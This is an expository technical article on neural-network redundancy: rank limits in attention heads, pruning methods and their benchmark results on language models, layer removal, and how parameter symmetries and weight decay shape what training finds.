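The size of an attention head's queries and keys limits the rank of its score table. If each query and key has 64 entries, the table of scores between tokens is a product of two matrices with an inner dimension of 64, so its rank is at most 64. With 100 tokens, the head can't give every token a score of 1 with itself and 0 with all others, because that table has rank 100. Unlike tying queries to keys, this limit still allows one token's score with another to differ from the score in the opposite direction. Each token can also still attend mostly to itself. If the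 queries and keys are evenly spaced points on a circle, two dimensions are enough to give each token its highest score with itself, and scaling up the scores concentrates its attention there as strongly as desired. Later layers may also compensate for one head's limits, so the rank limit alone doesn't prove that a whole transformer loses functions at every size.

### Sharing weights to enforce a symmetry

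Convolutional networks, which process images, use the same weights at every position. In one dimension, with the positions arranged in a ring to avoid edges, a layer might compute

yᵢ = ReLU(a·xᵢ₋₁ + b·xᵢ + c·xᵢ₊₁).

Shifting the input of a convolutional layer by one position shifts its output by one position. Stacking layers preserves this property, and summing over all positions after the last layer makes the final output unaffected by shifts. Such a network can count bright spots, but it can't report the brightness at position 1, however large it is. If each position also receives its own coordinate as an input, a network with enough channels can represent functions that depend on position.

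A network that enforces a symmetry may not be able to approximate every continuous function with that symmetry. In *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026) determined whether this is possible for networks that take another network's weights as input, for instance to predict that network's accuracy. Reordering the input network's hidden neurons doesn't change its function, so the networks that process it share their own weights so that their output doesn't depend on the order.

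Networks that take another network's weights as input can approximate any quantity that varies continuously and depends only on the function the input network computes. They can simulate the input network on any chosen example, so they can distinguish any two weight settings that compute different functions.

Other quantities, such as the sum of squared weights, don't depend on the order of the neurons but can differ between weight settings that give the same function. For these quantities, weight sharing can exclude more functions than the symmetry requires. Dayan and colleagues prove this using a pair of networks, given as inputs, whose second weight matrices have different ranks. In a small example of such a pair, each network has two hidden layers of four neurons with equal biases, and weights of 1 join each neuron to two neurons in the other layer. These connections can form one ring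 of eight neurons or two rings of four. If all the other weights are equal too, every neuron has identical surroundings in both networks. A weight-reading network that updates each neuron from its neighbours therefore gives the same output for both, although no reordering of the neurons turns one network into the other.

The problem disappears if no two biases in the same hidden layer are equal. The weight-reading network can then sort the neurons by bias and process the sorted list like an ordinary network, which makes it universal within the symmetric functions. Biases drawn from a continuous distribution are almost never equal, but rounding them to a few bits makes ties common.

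A fixed output size further limits weight-reading networks that output the weights of a new network. If the new network must have the same architecture as the one being read, it may be too small for the function it should compute. Dayan and colleagues let the model output eight networks and averaged their results. On a task of thickening handwritten digits stored as networks, this reduced the mean squared error of one design from 0.0196 to 0.0106, compared with 0.0160 for the best earlier method.

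## How many weights can be removed from a trained network?

Current methods can set about half of a large language model's weights to zero with little loss on standard tests and no retraining. With retraining, they can remove 90 per cent and the model still predicts text fairly well, but it loses much of its accuracy on multiple-choice questions and almost all of its ability to solve mathematical problems.

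These figures measure approximate redundancy. Fixing weights at exactly zero reduces the set of functions that a network of a given size can represent, so pruning can usually only keep the network's function close to the original on the data used to test it.

### Choosing which weight to delete

The simplest rule is to delete the smallest weights. In 1989 Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla proposed a better one, Optimal Brain Damage, which estimates how much each deletion would raise the loss. If the weights change by a small amount δ, then

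change in loss ≈ gᵀδ + ½·δᵀHδ,

where g holds the first derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and the matrix H holds the second derivatives. At the end of training g is close to zero, so the first term drops out. Deleting the weight wᵢ means changing it by −wᵢ, which gives the estimated cost, or saliency,

sᵢ = ½·Hᵢᵢ·wᵢ².

A small weight can therefore matter more than a large one if the loss is more sensitive to it. Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, and its training data are the inputs (4, 1) and (2, 1) with targets 6 and 4. It fits both exactly. If the loss is half the mean squared error, H₁₁ is the mean of x₁², which is 10, and H₂₂ is the mean of x₂², which is 1. The saliencies are 5 for w₁ and 2 for w₂. Deleting w₁, the smaller weight, changes both outputs to 2 and raises the loss from 0 to 5, whereas deleting w₂ changes them to 4 and 2 and raises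 the loss only to 2.

Saliency also has the advantage over size that it doesn't depend on how a ReLU network's weights are scaled. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but pruning by size would then keep more of the incoming weights and fewer of the outgoing ones. The saliencies stay the same, because wᵢ² grows a hundredfold for each incoming weight while Hᵢᵢ shrinks a hundredfold, and the reverse happens for each outgoing weight.

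Optimal Brain Damage estimates the effect of deleting several weights by adding up their saliencies, which ignores how the deletions interact. In the example, the saliencies add up to 7, but deleting both weights raises the loss to 13 because the two errors have the same sign and reinforce each other.

### Adjusting the weights that remain

In 1993 Babak Hassibi and David Stork published Optimal Brain Surgeon, which changes the remaining weights to make up for each deletion. It looks for the change δ that minimises ½·δᵀHδ while setting weight i to zero, so that δᵢ = −wᵢ. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for this condition, the minimum satisfies Hδ = −λeᵢ, where eᵢ is 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Solving for δ and choosing λ to meet the condition gives

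δ = −(wᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ)·H⁻¹eᵢ, at a cost of ½·wᵢ² / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.

In the example, the off-diagonal entries of H are the mean of x₁x₂, which is 3. The inverse of H then has diagonal entries 1 and 10, and off-diagonal entries −3:

| Deleted weight | Loss if the other weight stays fixed | Best value of the other weight | Loss after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 1 | 5 | w₂ = 5 | 0.5 |
| w₂ = 2 | 2 | w₁ = 1.6 | 0.2 |

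The adjustment reduces the error added by either deletion by nine-tenths. It works because x₁ and x₂ are correlated in the training data, so one input can partly replace the other. It can fail on other data. For the input (0, 1), the original network outputs 2, while the pruned network 1.6x₁ outputs 0.

### Early evidence of redundancy

In 2013 Misha Denil and colleagues showed that, in the best case, 95 per cent of a network's weights could be predicted from the rest without losing accuracy. They used regularities among the weights. In an image network, for example, a neuron's weights for neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a few of them are enough to estimate the others. This result concerns how many numbers training has to find. It doesn't show that the predicted weights could be set to zero, because the network still used them.

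In their 2018 paper on the lottery ticket hypothesis, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained small image classifiers, removed the smallest weights by fixing them at zero, returned the remaining ones to their initial values, and trained again. Subnetworks with less than 10 to 20 per cent of the weights often matched the full network's accuracy.

Later work qualified the hypothesis. Frankle and colleagues found that in larger networks, the weights had to be reset to their values from early in training rather than their initial values. Zhuang Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that, in their tests with a well-chosen learning rate, the original starting values were no better than new random ones. Both procedures require training the full network at least part of the way before finding the subnetwork.

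### Pruning a language model one layer at a time

For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so the usual approach is to prune each layer separately and keep its outputs close to the original ones on a small sample of text. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, H for this simpler problem has only 4,096 rows and columns, and all the layer's neurons share it.

SparseGPT, which Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh introduced in 2023, applies the idea of Optimal Brain Surgeon to each layer, deleting weights and adjusting the others to compensate. Wanda, by Mingjie Sun and colleagues, leaves the other weights unchanged. It ranks each neuron's weights by the size of the weight times the norm of the weight's input. Optimal Brain Damage's saliency gives the same ranking when error is measured at the layer's output, because Hᵢᵢ is then the mean squared input.

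Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Frontier*, measured how many weights these methods can remove. The table gives their results for LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. It shows perplexity on the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-2, where lower is better, and average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests.

| Sparsity | Wanda: perplexity | Wanda: accuracy | SparseGPT: perplexity | SparseGPT: accuracy |
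|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.47 | 59.7% | 5.47 | 59.7% |
| 50% | 6.92 | 55.8% | 7.01 | 56.3% |
| 60% | 10.79 | 49.7% | 10.20 | 51.1% |
| 70% | 76.32 | 35.4% | 27.12 | 41.4% |
| 80% | 4,096 | 32.6% | 107.3 | 32.2% |
| 90% | about 20,000 | 31.8% | 1,430 | 32.5% |

Random guessing would score about 36 per cent, because four of the tests have four answer choices per question and three have two. The model pruned with Wanda therefore does no better than guessing at 70 per cent sparsity, and the model pruned with SparseGPT does no better than guessing at 80 per cent.

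Lee and colleagues attribute the breakdown to pruning one layer at a time. Pruning makes each layer's outputs slightly wrong, and the errors build up through the later layers. The method also sets the early layers' weights before it reaches the later ones, so it never adjusts them together. Most fundamentally, it is designed to reproduce the original model's internal values, although a good sparse model might predict text just as well with different ones. More data helps this method only a little. In a test on a small model at 90 per cent sparsity, matching the internal values worked better with little text but soon stopped improving, while training on next-token prediction kept improving with more text.

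### Training the whole model towards sparsity

Their own method, ELSA, minimises the language model's actual loss. It keeps two copies of the weights, one that it trains and one that always has the required number of zeros. A penalty pulls the trained copy towards the sparse one, and the method regularly rebuilds the sparse copy by keeping the entries that matter most for the loss. A running total of the differences between the copies strengthens the pull where they continue to differ. On LLaMA-2-7B, ELSA reached a perplexity of 26.97 at 90 per cent sparsity. At 50 per cent, its perplexity was 7.50, slightly worse than Wanda's.

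Two methods from autumn 2026 remove weights gradually and train the model between removals. One is BEST, from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It uses the saliency of Optimal Brain Damage but replaces Hᵢᵢ with a running average of squared gradients, which Adam already computes. Sparsity rises quickly at first and then more slowly. With a target of 90 per cent, it reaches 52 per cent a quarter of the way through the pruning phase and 79 per cent at the halfway point.

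BEST ranks all the model's weights in a single list, so some layers can lose more than others. This works badly if the ranking is by size. In a small model, weights in the attention layers' value and output matrices were smaller than those elsewhere, and ranking by size deleted nearly all of them at 70 per cent sparsity. At 90 per cent sparsity, perplexity was 54.79 when ranking by size and 43.84 when ranking by saliency.

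*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces the other method, ETAPS. It saves memory by freezing the original weights and training corrections to only a small share of them. On LLaMA-2-7B, it needed one graphics processor instead of the four ELSA used, and about half the total processor time.

The next table compares the methods on LLaMA-2-7B by WikiText-2 perplexity. The last row is from Jang and colleagues, who deleted the smallest weights in one step and then trained the rest.

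| Method | Training tokens | 70% sparse | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA | 67 million | 13.20 | 26.97 | 38.91 | 55.94 |
| ETAPS | 67 million | 10.99 | 20.98 | 28.56 | 46.13 |
| BEST | 67 million | 12.58 | 18.84 | 24.34 | 41.05 |
| BEST | 524 million | 7.52 | 11.60 | 13.48 | 19.67 |
| smallest weights, then retraining | 524 million | 7.72 | 13.18 | 20.52 | 50.40 |

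Much of the progress comes from more training. At 90 per cent sparsity, even the crude method of deleting the smallest weights beats ELSA and ETAPS if the model then trains on eight times as much text, although the longer runs also used more varied text. The choice of method matters more as sparsity rises. BEST barely beats the crude method at 70 per cent sparsity, but its perplexity is less than half as high at 99 per cent.

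Gradual removal also matters mainly at high sparsity. When ETAPS deleted the weights in a single step, perplexity at 50 per cent sparsity was 6.54, slightly better than the 6.66 from gradual deletion. At 90 per cent, it was 34.17, compared with 20.98 from gradual deletion. Gradual deletion without training the corrections gave 463.

High sparsity can make a model faster, but only with suitable software. Jang and colleagues ran their 95 per cent sparse LLaMA-2-7B on a consumer graphics card with a program written for sparse matrices. The model produced 176 tokens per second instead of 54 and needed 2.2 gigabytes of memory instead of 13.6.

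### What perplexity misses

These models are worse than their perplexity suggests. At 90 per cent sparsity, BEST's LLaMA-2-7B scored 42.3 per cent on the seven multiple-choice tests, compared with 59.7 per cent for the original and about 36 per cent for guessing, so it kept just over a quarter of the original's advantage over guessing. At 99 per cent sparsity, it scored 37.8 per cent.

Tasks that require the model to write out an answer suffer more. Jang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B-Base on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), which it solved step by step, and on factual questions without answer options (NQ-Open):

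| Sparsity | Perplexity | Multiple choice | Factual questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.93 | 65.1% | 25.9% | 87.6% |
| 70% | 9.00 | 57.8% | 14.4% | 28.1% |
| 90% | 13.49 | 44.8% | 5.6% | 2.4% |
| 95% | 16.08 | 41.6% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| 99% | 23.39 | 39.0% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

At 70 per cent sparsity, the model lost about 7 points on multiple choice but nearly 60 on mathematics. One problem was to calculate the pay of someone who works 45 hours, at 10 dollars an hour for the first 40 and 12 dollars an hour for overtime. The original model gave the correct answer, 460 dollars. The 70 per cent sparse model wrote fluent arithmetic but added only one hour of overtime and got 412. At 95 per cent sparsity, the model repeated parts of the question.

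Mathematics may suffer first because a solution with several steps gives the model several chances to go wrong. Qwen3-8B-Base has not had the later training that turns base models into dedicated reasoning models. Jang and colleagues suggest that similar training after pruning might restore some of the lost ability, but they did not test this.

### Were the deleted weights idle?

A weight is idle if changing it alone never affects the output, like the outgoing weight of a dead neuron. Pruning can succeed even when the removed weights aren't idle. When Jang and colleagues deleted the smallest 70 per cent of LLaMA-2-7B's weights, perplexity rose from 5.47 to about 44,000. Training the remaining weights lowered it to 7.72. The original model had depended on the deleted weights, and the remaining weights could largely compensate for the deletion only after they were changed.

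The same thing happens in the two-weight example. The weight w₂ contributed 2 to both outputs, but it could be removed because retraining could increase w₁ from 1 to 1.6. A low loss after pruning and retraining therefore doesn't show what the deleted weights did in the original network.

The choice of test also affects which parts look unnecessary. Whole layers show this most clearly, because researchers can remove them one at a time and in many combinations.

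### Removing whole layers

A transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a model can skip the layer and pass the stream on unchanged. This makes the model faster on any hardware. Choosing which layers to remove is difficult, since there are about 10.5 million ways to remove 8 of 32.

In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) grouped layers in pairs, which made the problem small enough to solve exactly. They evaluated about 53,000 pruned versions of four language models. Apart from a few critical layers, mostly near the start, removing two nearby layers usually did more damage than the sum of removing each alone, just as deleting both weights did in the example. The extra damage shrank as the layers got farther apart and was close to zero beyond about ten layers. When they removed at least eight layers, the best choice was always to spread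 the removed layers out.

This advice reverses if the model is repaired after layers are removed. The repair uses least squares to fit a matrix that approximates the effect of a run of removed layers on the residual stream, then merges that matrix into the weights of the last layer before the gap. One matrix can replace a whole run, including the interactions between its layers, so the best choice is to remove a single block of adjacent layers, or a block and one other run.

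The order of the decisions therefore matters. With 12 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B removed, perplexity rose from 13.7 to 84.2 for the best choice without repair. Repairing that model reduced it to 44.1, but choosing the layers with the repair in mind gave 35.1. In one case, a repair even made things worse. Gemma-3-4B with eight layers removed went from 46.7 to 50.6, while the best choice for a repaired model reached 38.3. (These perplexities come from short passages, so they are higher than those in the tables above.)

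Different measures of importance also select different layers for removal. In LLaMA-2-7B, a method based on perplexity removes layers 10, 11, 14, 15, 23, 24 and 27, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *PCC*. A method that removes layers whose output points in nearly the same direction as their input selects layers 23 to 29, only three of which are on the first list.

The test used to choose which layers to remove can affect which abilities survive. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, some middle layers had little effect on the perplexity of Wikipedia text, so methods that minimise this perplexity removed them. The resulting models scored between 24 and 28 per cent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Guessing would score about 25 per cent, because each question has four options. Removing a quarter of the layers from deeper in the same models instead left scores of 67.1 and 68.4 per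 cent.

Su and colleagues then chose which layers to remove based directly on MMLU performance. With 15 of its 40 layers removed this way, Qwen3-14B scored 53.3 per cent, compared with at most 26.7 per cent under any other selection method they tested.

Removing neurons and attention heads is less drastic than removing layers, but it harms performance far more than deleting single weights. In *Prune, Update and Trim*, Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026) remove the hidden neurons with the weakest outputs and refit the remaining outgoing weights by least squares. They then remove the attention heads that matter least for perplexity. They describe 95 per cent sparsity as possible, but the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 6.4 to 39 at 50 per cent sparsity, 644 at 90 per cent and 1,696 at 95 per cent. Further training might lower these figures considerably, as it does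 after single weights are deleted.

### Pruning a large model or training a small one

Someone who needs a small model could train one from the start instead of pruning a large one. With 90 per cent of its weights removed by ETAPS, LLaMA-2-70B has about as many nonzero weights as the ordinary LLaMA-2-7B, but its perplexity was 11.69, more than twice the 7B model's 5.47. Longer retraining would probably narrow this gap. Jang and colleagues found that the sparse model did slightly better in two other pairs. OPT-1.3B at 90.5 per cent sparsity had a perplexity of 25.23, against 27.60 for the ordinary OPT-125M, and Qwen2.5-1.5B at 67 per cent sparsity had 12.03, against 12.87 for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

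These comparisons don't control for how much text each model saw in training. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, did so for Llama-3.1-8B's architecture. They trained the large model on 200 billion tokens, removed about half its parameters and retrained the result on 50 billion more. For comparison, they trained the same smaller architecture from random weights, once on those 50 billion tokens and once on all 250 billion. Each cell gives the WikiText-2 perplexity and the average accuracy on eight tests:

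| Method | What it removes | From scratch, 50 billion | Pruned and retrained | From scratch, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | layers | 10.77; 60.7% | 9.41; 64.4% | 9.01; 66.2% |
| Minitron-width | channels | 11.17; 59.9% | 9.01; 66.3% | 8.69; 67.5% |
| FLAP | channels and heads | 11.34; 57.7% | 7.97; 66.5% | 8.82; 65.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA | channels | 11.28; 58.4% | 8.63; 65.9% | 8.85; 65.3% |
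| SparseGPT | single weights | 10.47; 61.9% | 8.44; 67.5% | 8.59; 66.3% |
| Wanda | single weights | 10.66; 61.6% | 8.37; 68.1% | 8.57; 67.2% |

When both small models trained on 50 billion tokens, the pruned model clearly outperformed the one trained from scratch. Most of the difference disappeared when the model trained from scratch used all 250 billion tokens. Pruning is therefore an efficient way to obtain a smaller model if a good large one already exists.

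Xu and colleagues conclude that training from scratch for longer can match removing larger parts of a network, but not removing single weights. Their results only partly support this. Training from scratch overtook both Minitron methods, but FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, which also remove larger parts, stayed slightly ahead of it on both measures. FLAP's lead in accuracy was larger than that of either method that removes single weights.

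Training on the same number of tokens can also take different amounts of computation, because the computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For the methods that remove larger parts, training the small model on 250 billion tokens therefore took only about 60 per cent as much computation as training the large model, pruning it and retraining the result.

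The advantage of pruning over training from scratch also shrinks as more of the model is removed. With only 2 of the 32 layers left, the pruned model did about as well after retraining on 50 billion tokens as the same architecture trained from random weights on the same tokens.

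## Does training find the same function under equivalent parameterisations?

Gradient descent can end at different functions under two parameterisations, even when both can represent exactly the same functions and fit the same data. Weight decay can add to the difference because it penalises the weights rather than the function they compute.

### Same data, different answers

Suppose the model is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example is the input (2, 1) with target 5. Infinitely many pairs of slopes fit it, including (2, 1), (2.5, 0) and (0, 5). Gradient descent changes each slope in proportion to its input, so w₁ moves twice as far as w₂. If both slopes start close to zero, training ends close to (2, 1).

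Now write each slope as a product, wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. The model can still represent every pair of slopes, but with small steps each slope now moves uᵢ² + vᵢ² times as fast. The result depends on how the factors start:

| Start (both slopes 0.0001) | Final slopes | Output for the new input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| slopes trained directly | 2.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 |
| u = v = 0.01 | 2.49 and 0.02 | 0.02 |
| u = 10, v = 0.00001 | 2.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 |

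All three models start as the same function and fit the training example exactly. The last two also have the same formula, and differ only in which of many equivalent parameter settings they start from.

To see why, let g be the rate at which the loss changes with a slope w = uv. Then u changes at the rate −gv and v at the rate −gu, so u² and v² both change at the rate −2guv. Their difference u² − v² therefore stays constant throughout training, and

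u² + v² = √((u² − v²)² + 4w²).

If u² − v² is large, as in the last row, this speed hardly changes and the model learns like one with ordinary slopes. If u² − v² is zero, the speed is 2|w|, so a slope grows faster the larger it already is. Here log w₁ rises twice as fast as log w₂, so the model fits the data almost entirely with the first slope.

The result of training also depends on the starting function. If both slopes start at 1, with u = v = 1, training ends at (1.82, 1.35), close to the (1.80, 1.40) that direct training reaches.

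### Conserved quantities in attention

A quantity that stays constant during training, like u² − v², is called a conserved quantity. Exact conservation requires gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, found all the conserved quantities of an attention layer, apart from exceptional settings. For each head they are the entries of

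QᵀQ − KᵀK and VᵀV − OOᵀ.

If several heads share one key matrix, the first expression uses the sum of QᵀQ over those heads.

Training has fewer conserved quantities than symmetries. In a head with 64 dimensions, QᵀQ − KᵀK is a symmetric matrix with 2,080 distinct entries, but the query-key symmetry has 4,096 dimensions. The other 2,016 dimensions are rotations. The gradient is always at right angles to the directions in which a symmetry moves the weights, but a series of gradient steps can add up to a rotation, just as a car that can't roll sideways can manoeuvre into a parking space beside it. The starting weights therefore don't fully determine which of the equivalent settings training reaches.

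In practice, training takes steps of finite size, so conservation is only approximate. Nguyen and Montúfar trained a small character-level language model on Shakespeare for 20,000 steps of plain gradient descent. Most of the differences that are constant in theory drifted less than the corresponding sums, such as QᵀQ + KᵀK. For the value and output matrices in two of the six layers, this was true only for about the first 5,000 steps.

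### Sharpness and gradient size

Rescaling also changes how steeply the loss rises around a minimum. Take the loss ½(ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1. At such a point, the curvature in the steepest direction, called the sharpness, is a² + b², the same factor that sets how fast the slope of y = abx moves in training. It is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent multiplies a small error in the slope by about

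1 − η × sharpness,

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, this factor is 0.8 at (1, 1), so the error dies away. At (10, 0.1) it is −9, so training can't settle there.

Many researchers had linked flat minima to good performance on new data. In 2017 Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out that rescaling a ReLU network's neurons can make a minimum far sharper without changing the network's function. A measure of sharpness that changes under rescaling therefore can't explain on its own why one function does better than another on new data, though sharpness still affects where gradient descent can stop.

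Some engineers use gradient sizes to decide which parts of a trained model matter. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested whether these decisions stay the same when the weights change but the model's function does not. One such change multiplies a head's query matrix by c and divides its key matrix by c, which divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. Kim proved that, as long as none of these gradients is zero, choosing c separately for each head can put the heads in any order of gradient size.

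In 66 tests on single layers of trained text classifiers, typically only one of the three heads with the largest gradients was still in the top three after rescaling. In another test, Kim removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from the original and rescaled versions of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The two versions made identical predictions before pruning, but their rankings differed on four of the heads to remove. After pruning, accuracy was 50.92 per cent for the original, about the same as guessing, and 94.84 per cent for the rescaled version.

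This was the largest gap among 14 such tests, and Kim chose the scales deliberately. The public models needed only mild rescaling, by factors between 0.837 and 1.077, to give each pair of matrices equal norms. The rankings agreed in every test when the matrices in each pair were given equal norms before gradients were measured, and also when heads were ranked by the effect of removing them. A ranking can still lead to a harmful choice even if it is the same for both versions of a model.

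### Weight decay on a product favours zeros

When normalisation follows a layer, weight decay mainly changes the effective learning rate. When two weights multiply each other, it can also change which function fits best. For w = uv,

½(u² + v²) = |w| + ½(|u| − |v|)².

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when u and v have the same size. The smallest value of ½(u² + v²) for a given w is therefore |w|, so minimising a loss plus ½(u² + v²) gives the same best w as minimising the loss plus |w|. Statisticians call a penalty on absolute values an L1 penalty, and use it because it sets many parameters to exactly zero.

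For example, let the loss be (w − c)², where c is the value of w that best fits the data. Penalising w directly with ½w² gives w = 2c/3, which is zero only if c is. Penalising the factors is equivalent to penalising |w|, and gives w = c − ½ if c is above ½, and w = 0 if c is between 0 and ½. With c = 1.5, both penalties give w = 1. With c = 0.3, the first gives 0.2 and the second gives 0. The difference arises because the slope of ½w² approaches zero as w does, whereas the slope of |w| has magnitude 1 however small w becomes.

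Splitting w into three factors and penalising the average of their squares gives a penalty of |w|^(2/3), which pushes small weights towards zero even more strongly. All these models can represent the same values of w, so the preference for zeros comes entirely from how the weights are written.

Ziyin and Wang (2022), in *spred*, turned this into a training method for sparse networks. Gradient descent works poorly with an L1 penalty because |w| has a corner at zero, where the weights should end up. Their method replaces each weight with the product of two parameters, applies weight decay to both, and multiplies them back together after training. They proved that for any differentiable loss, each local minimum of the new problem corresponds to a local minimum of the L1 problem, and vice versa, so the change adds no bad minima.

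An image classifier with about 11 million weights usually reaches 93 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Trained with spred, it stayed above 90 per cent with only one weight in 500 left, about a fifth as many as the other tested methods needed. The extra factors lengthened training by less than 5 per cent. Spred can reach a sparse solution without a threshold, but stopping early and deleting the weights below a small threshold saves training time.

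### Low-rank attention

The same argument applies to products of matrices. Any matrix can be broken down into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along each axis, and another rotation or reflection. The amounts of stretching are its singular values, and the number that aren't zero is its rank. The sum of the singular values is the nuclear norm, written ‖W‖∗. If W = ABᵀ, then

½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) ≥ ‖W‖∗,

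where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. The two sides are equal when AᵀA = BᵀB. Penalising squared weights in A and B therefore acts like an L1 penalty on the singular values of W, which favours low rank.

*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves that the two penalties have the same local minima, provided W's rank is limited to what A and B allow. It also shows that the gap between the penalties shrinks exponentially under gradient flow, because weight decay makes the otherwise conserved difference AᵀA − BᵀB decay to zero. The pressure towards low rank can therefore affect training long before it converges.

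The simplest case is a linear network with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Suppose the best unpenalised matrix W has singular values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the loss is half the squared error, and the penalty strength is 0.5. Penalising the two factors of W subtracts 0.5 from each singular value and replaces any negative result with zero, which leaves 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. Penalising the entries of W divides every singular value by 1.5, so the rank stays at 5.

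In an attention head, weight decay on Q and K therefore pushes the product QKᵀ towards low rank, and weight decay on V and O does the same to VO. Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters and found that stronger weight decay on the attention layers reduced the rank of both products. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95 per cent of their sum. With MLP weight decay at 0.1, perplexity was 11.72 without attention weight decay, 11.67 when it was 0.1, and 11.70 when it was 0.25. These differences are about the size of the variation between runs.

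In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) later trained larger models, with about a billion parameters, and found a weaker effect. The usual weight decay of 0.1 left both products close to full rank. A value of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but barely changed that of the value-output product, although the theory predicts the same kind of pressure on both. Perhaps more of the value-output directions help prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. Both teams used AdamW, an optimiser that the theory covers only under simplifying assumptions.

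Models trained with stronger weight decay had a higher initial loss but did better after further training on reasoning tasks. With 140 training tokens per parameter, the initial loss was 2.609 for a decay of 0.1, 2.621 for 0.3 and 2.706 for 1.0. Han and colleagues suggest that low-rank attention may contribute to the better results, but stronger decay also reduced overfitting and changed the models' internal representations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

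### Removing symmetries from a network

Another way to study the effect of redundancy is to build networks with fewer symmetries and see how training changes. The difference is easy to see when averaging two trained networks. Consider

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A small network with no biases might have two hidden ReLU neurons with incoming weights 1 and −1. Swapping the neurons changes the order to −1 and 1 but leaves the function unchanged. Averaging the two settings makes both incoming weights zero, so the averaged network outputs zero everywhere. Researchers therefore usually reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging.

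Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, modified standard networks to reduce their symmetries. One way to do this is to freeze a different set of weights in each neuron, so that no two neurons can be swapped. They found that the loss stayed low along the straight line between the weights of two separately trained asymmetric networks, without any reordering of neurons. This suggests that symmetries cause much of the apparent distance between separately trained networks. It doesn't show that the networks compute the same function, since different functions can have a low loss.

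Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, removed the rotation symmetry of attention heads. In GPT-2 small, these rotations account for 580,608 dimensions. They added random biases to the queries and values, drew new ones for each batch of training text, and used the average biases once training was over. Training never adjusts these biases, so rotating a head's weights now changes its output. They trained on 500 million tokens with four optimisers and reported the better of two runs:

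| Optimiser | Loss with symmetry | Loss without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Conserving Descent | 3.93 | 3.35 | −0.58 |
| gradient descent with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 | −0.17 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 | −0.16 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 | +0.15 |

Energy Conserving Descent treats training as motion without friction. Silverstein and colleagues argue that rotation symmetry traps some of the energy in spinning motion that doesn't reduce the loss. AdamW scales the step for each weight separately, so it already breaks the rotation symmetry, which may be why it didn't benefit.

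The result depended heavily on another design choice, the activation function. These models used one with a learned slope for negative inputs. With GELU, the usual choice for GPT-2, the average gain for Energy Conserving Descent was only 0.03, compared with 0.49 in a similar set of runs with the learned slope.

Besides breaking a symmetry, a fixed query bias also raises or lowers a token's attention score whatever the query is, and the models learned to use this. One head in the first layer favoured words that often open a sentence, such as "Considering" and "Given". Some of the improvement may therefore come from this mechanism, or from the added noise, and not from the loss of redundancy.

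### Random weights favour simple functions

Some functions correspond to far more parameter settings than others, so random weights produce them more often. For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and "no" otherwise. It can compute 14 functions, and only two, "always yes" and "always no", don't depend on the inputs. But if all three parameters are chosen uniformly at random between −1 and 1, the neuron computes one of those two 54 per cent of the time.

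Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued in 2018 that a much stronger version of this bias helps explain why large networks do well on new data. They repeatedly drew random weights for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ possible rules for such inputs, so if all were equally likely, they would almost never see a repeat. Some rules recurred often, and these were simple, meaning that a short description could specify their outputs. If training selects among the rules that fit the data in roughly the same proportions as random weights do, it will usually find a simple one, which helps whenever the true rule is also simple.

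In 2025 Chris Mingard and colleagues varied the bias of random weights towards certain rules by changing the distribution of the initial weights. For small yes-or-no tasks, they combined this bias with how well each rule fitted the data and accurately predicted which rules gradient descent found.

The bias comes from differences in the size of each function's fibre, the set of weight settings that produce it. For example, when a function leaves some neurons idle, their weights can vary without changing the function. Reordering neurons doesn't explain the bias, because every function that needs all n neurons of a layer has the same n! orderings.

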